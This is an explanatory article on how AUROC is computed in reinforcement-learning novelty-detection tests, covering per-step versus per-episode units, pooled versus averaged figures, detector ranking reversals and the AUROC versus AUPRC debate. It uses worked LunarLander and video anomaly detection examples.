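# Per-step and per-episode AUROC in reinforcement learning novelty tests, and why detector rankings reverse

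## How a novelty test scores a detector

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action using a rule called its policy, receives a reward and moves to the next state. A policy that works under its training conditions may not work if they change after deployment, for example when a sensor fails, a joint stiffens or a load shifts. Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection or anomaly detection, is the attempt to detect such a change from the record of states and actions, early enough for a person or a backup controller to step in. A detector gives each time step an anomaly score, and a higher score means more evidence that something has changed.

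Researchers compare detectors with novelty tests. They let a trained agent run normally, perturb its sensors, actuators or physics partway through, and check whether the detector's scores reveal the change. They usually summarize the result with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the scores separate positive cases from negative ones. The name doesn't specify what counts as a case, so two papers can report AUROC for the same detector but compute different quantities.

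### One test from start to finish

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests detectors on LunarLander-v3, a small simulated game in which a craft must land on a pad. Eight numbers describe the state: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for the rate of turning, and two flags for whether each leg touches the ground. The policy can do nothing or fire the left, main or right engine. It is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action. After 210,000 training steps it landed reliably, with an average return of about 230, and Mittag and colleagues kept it fixed from then on.

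An episode is one run from reset to termination or the step limit, here 500 steps, numbered 0 to 499. The detectors train only on thirty clean (unperturbed) episodes. There are twenty test episodes for each of nine perturbations. The perturbation starts at step 166, called the onset, and lasts to the end of the episode. Each perturbed episode has a clean twin with the same random seed. Every detector scores every step of both runs. Each step of the perturbed run is labeled 0 before onset and 1 from onset on, so one perturbed episode has 166 zeros and 334 ones.

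Five of the nine perturbations edit a finished recording. They add noise to the state, set some readings to zero, shuffle some readings across time, shift the whole distribution of observations, or replace each state with an earlier one. The other four act on the live simulation, so the policy reacts to the fault and the run takes a different course. In these, an engine command sticks, every change of state is multiplied by a constant factor, the changes are multiplied only when the main engine fires, or the factor rises gradually over 200 steps. A live fault makes the perturbed run diverge from its twin after onset, so a detector may pick up the fault's consequences without access to its cause. Mittag and colleagues make this point about the stuck engine, where a detector that measures only how unusual the states are did best.

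The labels record when the perturbation is switched on, which can differ from when it has an effect. In the creeping fault, the factor starts at 1, which changes nothing, and the ramp takes up 200 of the 334 positive steps. In the main-engine fault, steps on which another engine fires are unaltered but still labeled 1, so a detector that responded perfectly to every altered transition, and to nothing else, would have an AUROC below 1. The main-engine fault was the hardest of the live faults in the benchmark, and the labels may be part of the reason.

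Earlier tests follow the same plan with different settings. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, recorded 10,000 clean runs in each of seven environments, including LunarLander, and 1,000 perturbed runs for each type of perturbation, with the onset at a random time. They kept the perturbations mild enough that the agent did not crash soon afterwards, because a crash is trivial to detect. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, also drew the onset at random, and fitted their detectors on 50 clean episodes. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, added noise from the first step and at onset changed only its pattern over time, not its size, so there was no sudden arrival of noise at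 onset for a detector to react to.

### The detectors

Seven detectors recur in these tests.

- PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model of Haider and colleagues, predicts the next state from the current state and action many times over, and its score is the error of the best of those predictions.
- DEXTER, from Nasvytis and colleagues, computes a large set of time-series statistics over the last ten states and passes them to isolation forests, collections of random decision trees in which an unusual point separates from the rest after few splits.
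- The rolling time-series features detector likewise summarises a sliding window by statistics such as mean, variance and slope, and scores how far these lie from their clean values.
- Kernel density estimates how densely the clean data cover each region of the state space and gives high scores in sparse regions.
- Ensemble disagreement trains several prediction models on different resamples of the clean data and scores the variance of their predictions.
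- CUSUM keeps a running sum of the amounts by which some statistic exceeds its clean reference level, and resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative.
- Lyapunov divergence measures how quickly the current trajectory and its nearest neighbour among the clean ones move apart.

Although "per-step" describes what the evaluator compares, several of these scores depend on data from more than one step. A CUSUM score carries over evidence from far back in the episode. Mittag and colleagues' Lyapunov formula uses states from several steps ahead, so a score just before onset can already include perturbed states.

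### AUROC as a probability over pairs

Take one positive case and one negative case at random. AUROC is the probability that the positive has the higher score, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^{+} > S^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Pr(S^{+} = S^{-})$$

Here $S^{+}$ is the score of the positive case and $S^{-}$ is the score of the negative case. The definition is the same for any kind of case. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) applies it to language models' attempts at reasoning problems, and *Look Inside Each Video* (Song and Lee, 2026) applies it to frames of surveillance-style video.

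Suppose a detector scores two steps before onset at 0.2 and 0.5, and three steps after onset at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Pairing each pre-onset step with each post-onset step gives six pairs. Each cell below holds 1 if the post-onset score is higher, 0 if it is lower and ½ for a tie.

| Post-onset score | Against 0.2 | Against 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | ½ |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The cells add up to 4.5, and 4.5 divided by 6 is 0.75.

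The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve is also 0.75. The curve plots the share of positives at or above a threshold against the share of negatives at or above it, as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. For the five scores, it runs from (0, 0) up to (0, ⅓), diagonally to (½, ⅔), up to (½, 1) and across to (1, 1). The area under the left half is ¼, and the area under the right half is ½.

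AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the 0.9 to 900 would leave every cell in the table unchanged. A detector that gives everything the same score ties in every pair and gets exactly 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that positives tend to score lower than negatives. Unlike AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, AUROC doesn't depend on the share of positives, because each pair contains one positive and one negative.

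AUROC does not set the threshold a detector needs to raise an alarm, so a detector can order the steps well and still raise its alarm late if its threshold is too high. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore also report the number of steps a detector needs before it declares an episode anomalous, and Mittag and colleagues report the detection delay, the number of steps from onset to the first alarm.

### Steps, windows and episodes

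Per-step AUROC treats each time step as a separate case. One perturbed LunarLander episode has 334 positive steps and 166 negative steps, which makes 55,444 pairs. The AUROC measures whether steps after the change tend to score higher than the negative steps, and each step that does raises the detector's result.

A window is a block of consecutive steps with one score and one label. If the evaluator cuts the 500 steps into blocks of ten, the block from step 160 to step 169 contains six clean steps and four perturbed ones, and the evaluator needs a rule for whether to count it as a positive. Sliding windows produce more of these mixed cases because they overlap. If ten-step windows advance one step at a time, nine of them contain both clean and perturbed steps.

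In per-episode AUROC, each run counts once. Perturbed runs are the positives and clean runs are the negatives, so computing it requires clean evaluation runs. Comparing twenty perturbed LunarLander episodes with their twenty clean counterparts would give 400 pairs for each kind of perturbation. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) also compares whole runs, failed against successful, although its task is predicting failure in language-model agents rather than detecting novelty in reinforcement learning.

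Per-step AUROC suits an engineer who wants to find when a sensor began to drift in a recorded flight, and so needs scores that rise at the right steps. Per-episode AUROC suits an operator who wants to know which of a robot fleet's runs went wrong last night, and so needs one score per run that can be compared across runs.

Mittag and colleagues calculate their metrics separately for each episode and then average them over the twenty episodes. Danesh and Fern do the same with their test sequences. Both loosely describe an AUROC "per" episode or sequence, which can be confusing because the positives and negatives are time steps. Both figures are therefore per-step AUROC averaged over episodes.

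### The four choices behind a reported number

Four choices determine the AUROC in a results table: the unit (step or episode), the source of the negatives, the method of combining episodes, and the aggregation rule, which turns many step scores into one.

Most tests take their negatives from the steps before onset in the same run, which requires no extra data. But those steps also come from an earlier phase of the task. In LunarLander, the craft is still descending in many of them, while in later steps it may be on the ground. The alternative is to use the clean twin's scores at the same time steps as negatives. Mittag and colleagues call this matched-time comparison and use it for their main results.

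With several episodes, the evaluator can pool all the steps and compute a single AUROC, or compute one AUROC per episode and average them. Only pooling compares perturbed steps from one episode with clean steps from another, and these comparisons can change the result a good deal if the detector's scores are generally higher in some episodes than in others. Video anomaly detection researchers, including Song and Lee, call the pooled figure Micro-AUROC and the average over videos Macro-AUROC.

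When a detector scores each step but the test evaluates a larger unit, such as an episode, an aggregation rule combines the step scores into one score per unit. Common rules are the maximum, the mean and the sum. The rule is as much a part of the test as of the detector, because different rules can rank the same episodes differently.

All four reinforcement learning tests use the step as the unit, so none needs an aggregation rule to calculate its AUROC.

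| Test | Onset | Negatives | Combining episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern | random | steps before onset | average over test runs |
| Haider and colleagues | random | steps before onset | wording fits pooling or averaging |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | random, at least 5 steps from either end | steps before onset | wording fits pooling or averaging |
| Mittag and colleagues | step 166 | steps before onset, or the clean twin's steps at the same times | average over 20 runs per perturbation |

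The uncertain entries matter to anyone who wants to compare a new detector with published figures. Haider and colleagues state that they calculate all metrics "for transitions and labels from 100 episodes", which leaves the reader to guess which of two computations to run.

### A spike and a slow rise

An example with two invented detectors and a four-step episode shows how the choices can change which detector ranks higher. The perturbation begins at the third step. Each detector scores one perturbed run and one clean run from a different seed.

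| Detector | Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | perturbed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Spike | clean | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Slow rise | perturbed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Slow rise | clean | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Within the perturbed run, the slow-rise detector looks better. Both of its scores after onset are higher than both of its scores before, whereas the spike detector's score jumps once and then drops below its starting level. A spike to 0.9 counts no more in this comparison than a spike to 0.4 would, because both exceed the same earlier scores.

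If each run is scored by its highest per-step score, the spike detector gives the perturbed run 0.9 and the clean run 0.3, which ranks them correctly by a wide margin. The slow-rise detector gives the perturbed run 0.4, but a single stray score in the clean run reaches 0.5, so it ranks the clean run as more suspicious. Using the mean instead of the maximum restores the correct order for the slow-rise detector, but only by a small margin.

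## Per-step AUROC: pooling all steps or averaging over episodes

Pooled and averaged AUROC can disagree even for a detector that ranks the steps within every episode perfectly. Suppose a detector scores two four-step episodes, and the perturbation begins at the third step of each.

| Episode | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

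Within each episode, every post-onset score is higher than every pre-onset score, so both episodes have an AUROC of 1, and so does their average. Pooling the steps gives sixteen pairs of one post-onset and one pre-onset score. The post-onset score is higher in all eight pairs that come from a single episode. It is also higher in the four pairs that compare the second episode's post-onset scores with the first's pre-onset scores, but lower in the four that compare the first episode's post-onset scores with the second's pre-onset scores. The pooled AUROC is therefore 12/16, or 0.75.

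The difference arises because the second episode's scores are ten higher throughout. This could happen in LunarLander if some starting conditions make the craft's motion harder to predict, because a detector based on prediction error would then give high scores for the whole run.

Whether this should count against the detector depends on how people will use it. If an operator needs one alarm threshold for all runs, a threshold low enough to catch the change in the first episode would set off the alarm at step 1 of the second. An engineer who examines one recording at a time to find the onset doesn't have this problem. Pooled AUROC better reflects the operator's needs, and averaged AUROC the engineer's.

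### Splitting the pooled figure

Song and Lee derived an exact relation between the two kinds of comparison for video frames. Their proof uses only labels and scores, so it also holds for the steps of an episode.

Let episode $i$ have $a_i$ positive steps and $n_i$ negative steps. A clean episode has $a_i = 0$. All episodes together have $A = \sum_i a_i$ positives and $N = \sum_i n_i$ negatives. Pooling compares every positive with every negative, giving $AN$ pairs. In $W = \sum_i a_i n_i$ of these pairs, both steps come from the same episode.

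Now count the correctly ordered pairs, with ties counting half. Let $C_{\text{within}}$ be the count for pairs from the same episode and $C_{\text{cross}}$ the count for pairs from different episodes. Then

$$\text{pooled AUROC} = \frac{C_{\text{within}} + C_{\text{cross}}}{AN} = \frac{W}{AN}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{within}}}{W} + \frac{AN - W}{AN}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{cross}}}{AN - W}$$

The second fraction in each product is itself an AUROC, one for pairs within episodes and one for pairs across episodes. With $w = W/AN$, this becomes

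$$\text{pooled AUROC} = w \times \text{within-episode AUROC} + (1 - w) \times \text{cross-episode AUROC}$$

In the example above, $w$ is 8/16, the within-episode AUROC is 1 and the cross-episode AUROC is 0.5, which gives 0.75 again.

The weight $w$ depends only on the labels and the episode boundaries, so it is the same for every detector in a test. Running $k$ times as many episodes of the same kind multiplies $W$ by $k$ but $AN$ by $k^2$, so $w$ falls to $w/k$. Song and Lee call this decrease temporal dilution. Adding episodes therefore makes the pooled AUROC less sensitive to whether the scores rise at onset, even though it usually makes the result more precise. If the cross-episode AUROC stays fixed, improving the within-episode AUROC from 0.5 to 1 adds only $w/2$ to the pooled AUROC.

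The within-episode AUROC in the formula weights each episode by its number of pairs, $a_i n_i$, whereas the plain average over episodes weights them all equally. The two are identical if all perturbed episodes have the same length and onset. With random onsets they can differ considerably. In a 500-step episode, an onset after 250 steps gives 62,500 pairs, and an onset after 5 steps gives 2,475. The plain average gives both episodes the same weight, although the second has only five pre-onset steps to compare with the post-onset steps.

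### The LunarLander test, with and without clean runs

Suppose all twenty perturbed LunarLander episodes last the full 500 steps. Together they have 6,680 positive steps and 3,320 negative steps, so pooling gives 22,177,600 pairs. There are 55,444 pairs within each episode, or 1,108,880 in all, so $w$ is exactly 1/20.

An evaluator might also add twenty clean 500-step episodes to the pool to check for false alarms. This adds 10,000 negatives and no positives. The number of same-episode pairs stays the same, but each positive step is now compared with 13,320 negatives, of which 166 come from its own episode. The weight of same-episode pairs therefore drops to 166/13,320, or about 1.2%. Ordering the steps perfectly within every episode, rather than randomly, would now add about 0.006 to the pooled AUROC.

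Consider a scorer that gives every step of an episode the same score. It gives all perturbed episodes 1 and all clean episodes 0, so it knows which runs went wrong but has no information about when. Each positive step beats the 10,000 steps from clean runs and ties with the 3,320 pre-onset steps from perturbed runs:

$$\text{pooled AUROC} = \frac{10{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 3{,}320}{13{,}320} = \frac{11{,}660}{13{,}320} \approx 0.875$$

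Its within-episode AUROC is 0.5, because every pair within an episode is a tie. If the evaluator removes the clean runs, all the remaining pairs are ties as well, and the pooled AUROC falls to 0.5. Giving the perturbed episodes different constants wouldn't change the pooled AUROC. With equal numbers of positives and negatives in every episode, scoring one episode above another ranks as many pairs correctly as incorrectly.

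That cancellation fails when the onset varies. Song and Lee prove that the best a constant-score method can do is to order the episodes by their share of positive steps. Suppose there are many equally long perturbed episodes, with onsets spread evenly from start to end. Let $v$ be the onset as a fraction of the episode. The negatives have density $2v$ over onset times, since late-onset episodes contain more of them, and the share of positives from episodes with an onset earlier than $v$ is $2v - v^2$. The best constant scorer orders

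$$\int_0^1 2v\,(2v - v^2)\,dv = \frac{5}{6}$$

of the pairs correctly. A test with random onsets therefore allows a pooled AUROC of up to about 0.83 with no ordering at all inside the episodes, even if every run is perturbed. A real detector is unlikely to reach this ceiling by accident, since the scores would have to follow the onset time from run to run. Early crashes have a similar effect, because they leave some runs with fewer post-onset steps than others.

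### When the ranking reverses

The decomposition also gives the exact condition for a ranking reversal. Suppose detector A beats detector B within episodes but trails it across episodes. A loses the pooled comparison if its cross-episode deficit exceeds $w/(1-w)$ times its within-episode lead. That factor is 1/19 with twenty perturbed LunarLander runs and about 1/79 with the clean runs added.

The figures below are invented, with $w$ = 1/20.

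| Detector | Within-episode AUROC | Cross-episode AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.805 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.807 |

Detector A is much better at telling earlier steps from later ones in the same run. Its AUROC is 0.15 higher than detector B's when averaged over episodes, but 0.002 lower when all steps are pooled. A detector can therefore score slightly better than another on pooled AUROC and much worse on the average over episodes.

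### Measurements from video

Song and Lee measured how much this matters in video anomaly detection, where a detector scores each frame and the standard evaluation pools the frames of all test videos. Their main experiments used weakly supervised detectors, which are trained on labels that indicate whether a video contains an anomaly, such as a fight or a robbery, but not when it happens. They trained five detectors with two kinds of pretrained visual features on four benchmarks, three times each, for 120 runs in total.

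On these benchmarks, only 0.071% to 0.388% of the pairs contain two frames from the same video. The pooled AUROC is therefore almost identical to the cross-video AUROC, however well the detector ranks frames within each video.

Song and Lee first tested the consequences with classifiers that give each video a single score, which they copied to all of its frames. These classifiers learned from the same video-level labels as the detectors. The best of them reached pooled AUROCs between 0.814 and 0.972, but their within-video AUROC was necessarily 0.5 because every frame in a video had the same score.

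The second test removed the timing information from real detectors' scores. Song and Lee replaced every frame's score with the mean score of its video and recomputed the pooled AUROC. Over the 120 runs, a median of 98.8% of the margin above 0.5 remained, and 116 runs kept at least 90%. The lowest figure was 78.1%, on UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos. In some runs the pooled AUROC even rose, which is possible because taking the mean changes the comparisons between videos as well as removing those within them.

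Finally, they compared how pooled and within-video AUROC rank ten configurations (five detectors, each with two kinds of features). These make 45 pairs on each benchmark. A pair counts as reversed if one configuration has the higher pooled AUROC and the other has the higher within-video AUROC.

| Benchmark | Test videos | $w$ | Best one-score classifier, pooled AUROC | Median margin kept | Reversed pairs, of 45 |
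|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | 199 | 0.140% | 0.972 | 99.3% | 23 |
| UCF-Crime | 290 | 0.388% | 0.814 | 92.6% | 9 |
| XD-Violence | 800 | 0.071% | 0.908 | 100.0% | 15 |
| MSAD | 240 | 0.206% | 0.898 | 100.1% | 31 |

In total, 78 of 180 pairs (43%) reversed. Averaging AUROC over videos with equal weights, instead of weighting by the number of pairs, gave 77 reversals. On MSAD, the rank correlation between pooled and within-video AUROC was −0.53, so configurations that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

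One reversal occurs on ShanghaiTech between S3R and CLIP-TSA, two detectors that use the same visual features. S3R has the higher pooled AUROC (0.9799 against 0.9774), but CLIP-TSA has the higher within-video AUROC (0.826 against 0.772) and the higher equal-weight average (0.819 against 0.800). A reader of the pooled results would choose S3R by a margin of 0.0025, even though it is worse at locating the event.

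Pooling can distort the size of the gap between two detectors as well as its direction. On the same benchmark and features, CLIP-TSA beats a third detector, RTFM, by only 0.017 in pooled AUROC. The gap in within-video AUROC is 0.376, because RTFM scores 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

Song and Lee acknowledge that they did not estimate the uncertainty of the differences between detectors. Each configuration's figure is a mean of three training runs, and some of the 78 reversals may involve detectors that are practically tied. Frames from the same video are also far from independent, so the figures are less precise than they would be with the same number of independent frames. Annotators' disagreement about when an event in a video begins and ends adds to the uncertainty.

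### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The decomposition and the method of calculating $w$ carry over unchanged. The percentages in the video study do not, because they depend on the detectors, on how much videos differ from one another, and on the mix of normal and anomalous videos in each test set.

Pooled AUROC depends heavily on that mix. In the ShanghaiTech test set above, 155 of the 199 videos contain no anomaly. Song and Lee also scored CLIP-TSA on just the 44 videos that do. Its pooled AUROC was 0.977 on the full set and 0.686 on the 44 videos, while its within-video AUROC hardly changed. When each score was replaced with the video's mean, pooled AUROC was still 0.959 on the full set but fell to 0.452 on the 44 videos. Most of the high pooled AUROC on the full set therefore came from telling anomalous videos from normal ones, which is the same effect as in the LunarLander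 constant-score calculation, here in real data.

Most reinforcement learning tests resemble the smaller set, because every test episode contains a perturbation. Their detectors also train only on clean runs, much as semi-supervised video detectors learn from normal footage. Song and Lee tested several of these video detectors on a different split of ShanghaiTech, in which all 107 videos contain an anomaly. Mean replacement lowered the pooled AUROC of one detector, TrajVAD-P, from 0.886 to 0.619. Its within-video AUROC before the replacement was 0.916. The value of $w$ was still only 0.8%, so a small $w$ means that the pooled AUROC can't establish whether a detector ignores timing, not that it does.

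Episodes in reinforcement learning probably differ less than surveillance videos do, because one policy produces all the runs in one environment, whereas the videos show different scenes. The tester also chooses when to switch on the perturbation, so its onset is not in dispute. But even small differences between episodes can decide the pooled ranking when $w$ is 1% or less, and only a calculation on the actual scores can show whether they do.

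Song and Lee recommend reporting the pooled figure, the within-video figure and the equal-weight average together, along with $w$. This takes a reinforcement learning tester almost no extra work, since all of them come from the same scores. None of them replaces a check on clean runs. A clean run has no positives and therefore no AUROC, so a detector can raise constant false alarms on clean runs without lowering the equal-weight average.

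### What published reinforcement learning tests report

Song and Lee surveyed 113 video papers and found that 112 report a frame-level AUROC or average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, while only 10 report an AUROC averaged over videos. Reinforcement learning has no such convention.

In an early study, *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) altered entire environments, whereas the tests described so far introduce a change partway through an episode. They changed physical constants such as gravity and pole length in two balancing tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. They then tested whether the agent's uncertainty about its own outputs was higher in the altered versions.

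Judging by their wording, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro appear to have compared single observations from the altered and unaltered environments, though they don't define the unit of their AUROC or state whether they pooled or averaged. No run in their design contains both kinds of observation, so there are no within-episode pairs, $w$ is 0, and an average of within-episode AUROCs is undefined. If they pooled the observations, every pair comes from two different runs, and a detector that gives all observations in a run the same score could reach an AUROC of 1. Their AUROC would then measure whether observations from altered runs look different from observations from normal runs. It can't be compared with Danesh and Fern's figures, which measure whether scores rise after a change within a run.

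The way the paper summarizes repeated trials can also affect the ranking. Its main tables give the best AUROC out of five trials, and an appendix gives the mean. For Pong with a medium level of impulse noise, which sets random pixels to black or white, the best trial of a method called MC DropConnect beats the best trial of an ensemble by 0.775 to 0.769. On the mean, the ensemble leads by 0.759 to 0.756. Both gaps are smaller than the spread between trials, so it is sensible to treat the methods as tied, even though the main table alone would suggest that MC DropConnect is better.

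The wording of Haider and colleagues' account of their metrics leans towards pooling, but the caption of their comparison with Danesh and Fern's benchmark describes all values as "averaged over 100 episodes". For equally long episodes with evenly spread random onsets, the average of $v(1-v)$ is 1/6 and the averages of $v$ and $1-v$ are each 1/2, so pooling $M$ episodes gives

$$w = \frac{M/6}{(M/2)^2} = \frac{2}{3M}$$

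With 100 episodes, within-episode pairs make up about 0.7% of all pairs. If Haider and colleagues pooled all steps, these pairs have almost no weight in their figures, but if they averaged over episodes, their figures use only these pairs.

This choice affects a published ranking. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the scores of RIQN, Danesh and Fern's detector, so they copied them from the original paper and compared them with new scores for their own detector, PEDM. PEDM scored higher in three of seven environments, in one of them by only 0.01. The RIQN scores are averages over runs, so if the PEDM scores are pooled, the comparison mixes two quantities.

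The distinction matters less for detectors that give yes-or-no answers. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, built a detector of this kind. It compares several predictions from a learned model of the environment and flags a step when an inequality between them fails, so the user has no threshold to set. They tested it on 300 episodes for each altered environment. Pooling graded scores from 300 runs with the same onset and length would give a $w$ of 1/300. For a yes-or-no flag, however, AUROC reduces to

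$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{share of positives flagged} - \text{share of negatives flagged})$$

If every episode has the same number of positives and the same number of negatives, averaging these shares over episodes gives the same result as pooling the steps. The flag puts all episodes on a common scale, so offsets between episodes can't make the two results differ.

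## Long pre-onset segments and class imbalance

The onset time sets the balance between positive and negative steps. If an episode has $T$ steps and the perturbation lasts from step $t^*$ to the end, the share of positive steps, or prevalence, is

$$\pi = \frac{T - t^*}{T}$$

Mittag and colleagues place the onset a third of the way into a 500-step episode, which makes 66.8% of the steps positive. Negatives are therefore the minority, whereas most advice about class imbalance concerns rare positives. The balance also depends on how long the run lasts. If the craft crashes after 250 steps, 84 of them, or 33.6%, are positive.

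Nasvytis and colleagues point out that their random onsets give a balanced dataset in expectation. In a single 500-step episode, however, the prevalence can be anywhere from 1% to 99%, because the onset can fall as close as five steps from either end. Even after pooling twenty such episodes, the prevalence would vary from test to test, mostly between about 38% and 62%.

### What AUROC ignores

At a given threshold, the true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of positive steps that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative steps that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are positive. It depends on both rates and on the prevalence:

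$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a detector flags 60% of positive steps and 1% of negative steps. With onset at step 166 of 500, it flags about 200 of the 334 positives and fewer than two of the 166 negatives, so its precision is 0.99. With onset at step 490, it flags six of the ten positives and about five of the 490 negatives, so its precision is 0.55. Both tests give the same point on the ROC curve. AUROC depends only on the true and false positive rates, so it doesn't reflect that nearly half the alarms in the second test are false.

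### Why AUPRC values from different onsets don't compare

AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A detector that scores at random flags positives and negatives at the same rate, so its precision at every threshold and its AUPRC both equal the prevalence of positives, apart from sampling error. The chance level is therefore 0.668 with onset at step 166 and 0.02 with onset at step 490. In the matched-time comparison of Mittag and colleagues, each perturbed step has one clean counterpart, so the chance level is 0.5.

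The table below compares detector A, described above, with a second invented detector, B, which flags 90% of positive steps and 20% of negative steps. Both have binary outputs, so AUPRC, calculated as average precision, is recall times the precision of the flagged steps, plus the remaining recall times $\pi$.

| Onset (of 500) | Prevalence | AUPRC of A | AUPRC of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | 66.8% | 0.862 | 0.877 |
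| 250 | 50% | 0.790 | 0.786 |
| 490 | 2% | 0.338 | 0.078 |

The AUROC is 0.795 for A and 0.850 for B at every onset. B has the higher AUPRC with the early onset, but A's is much higher with the late one, although neither detector has changed.

Subtracting the chance level does not make the values comparable. For detector A, subtraction leaves 0.194 with the early onset and 0.318 with the late one, so the late test looks better. Dividing each difference by the largest possible difference, $1-\pi$, gives 0.585 and 0.325, so the early test looks better. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tried both corrections, and simple division by the chance level, on simulated classifiers. None of the three removed the effect of prevalence, because the size of that effect depends on the shape of each classifier's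 curve.

### The dispute over which measure to use

Researchers who prefer precision-recall measures for imbalanced data often cite *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006). Davis and Goadrich argued that precision-recall curves are more informative than ROC curves when the classes are highly skewed, and that optimizing the area under one curve does not necessarily optimize the area under the other. They also proved that one curve dominates another in ROC space if and only if it does so in precision-recall space. A change of onset alone can therefore reverse an AUPRC ranking only if the ROC curves cross. The ROC curves of A and B cross because A is better at low false-positive rates and B is better at high ones.

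Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots can mislead readers about how reliable a classifier's positive predictions are, whereas precision measures this directly. In their example, a classifier with a true-positive rate of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4 has a precision of 0.6 on ten positives and ten negatives, but 0.33 on five positives and fifteen negatives.

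The most detailed objection comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They wrote both measures as averages over the scores $t$ of the positive cases:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(S>t)}\right]$$

Here $P(S>t)$ is the share of all cases that score above $t$. This share is small when $t$ is high, so AUPRC penalizes false positives near the top of the ranking most heavily, while AUROC weights all false positives equally. McDermott and colleagues proved that correcting a misordered pair of neighbors in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is, but raises AUPRC more if the pair is nearer the top.

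For example, suppose five steps, ranked from highest score to lowest, are negative, positive, positive, negative, positive. Swapping the top two raises AUROC from 2/6 to 3/6, and so does swapping the bottom two. Average precision rises from 0.589 to 0.756 with the top swap, but only to 0.639 with the bottom one. The formulas assume independently drawn cases, and the steps of an episode are not independent, but this doesn't affect the example because the swaps are made in a fixed list.

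On this account, the choice between the measures should depend on which errors matter, not on how rare the positives are. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind and for uses where misses are serious. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better under imbalance, 167 of which cited no source for the claim. The paper most often miscited for it was by Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision-recall curve under imbalance but never claimed that the area under it was a better measure than AUROC.

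In OOD-RL-Bench's matched-time results, AUROC and AUPRC rank Lyapunov divergence and CUSUM differently even though the classes are exactly balanced, so imbalance can't explain the reversal. Lyapunov divergence has the higher mean AUROC (0.539 to 0.495) but the lower mean AUPRC (0.530 to 0.556). Both detectors are close to chance, so their order is weak evidence of their quality. At the top of the table, PEDM leads the rolling time-series features detector by 0.035 on AUROC but by only 0.004 on AUPRC.

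In simulations by McDermott and colleagues with one group at 5% positives and another at 1%, selecting changes by AUPRC favored the 5% group, and in the more realistic version it lowered the AUROC of the 1% group. The effect was mixed on real datasets whose groups had similar prevalences. A pooled novelty test with random onsets has groups with different prevalences, because early-onset episodes consist mostly of positives. It is an open question whether tuning a detector on pooled AUPRC would favor those episodes, because their theorem assumes calibrated probabilities, which novelty scores usually are not.

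Later papers still disagree about whether AUROC is misleading under class imbalance. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) agrees with McDermott and colleagues, arguing that AUPRC is lower under imbalance because it measures something different, not because AUROC overestimates performance. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier and says AUROC can be misleading under severe imbalance. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC because its method must limit the proportion of false positives among detections, which a low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee. *Window Size Versus Accuracy Experiments in Voice Activity Detectors* (2026), a study of software that detects speech in audio, reports both AUROC and AUPRC.

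Advocates of precision are right that an operator needs to know how many alarms will be false, and that AUROC doesn't provide this. But as their critics correctly point out, this doesn't make AUROC inflated or AUPRC a better general measure of a detector. The critics have a further argument in novelty tests, because the tester chooses the prevalence. A detector with a precision of 0.99 in a test with onset at step 166 would have a precision of about 0.006 on a robot that is faulty on one step in 10,000, at the same true-positive and false-positive rates. An operator can calculate that figure from the ROC point and an estimate of how often faults occur, but not from the test's AUPRC.

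AUROC has a different weakness because it includes thresholds no operator would use. Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates up to a chosen limit and is still independent of prevalence. They use a limit of 10%. In a novelty test, that would still allow 50 flagged steps in a clean 500-step run, so a lower limit may be more useful.

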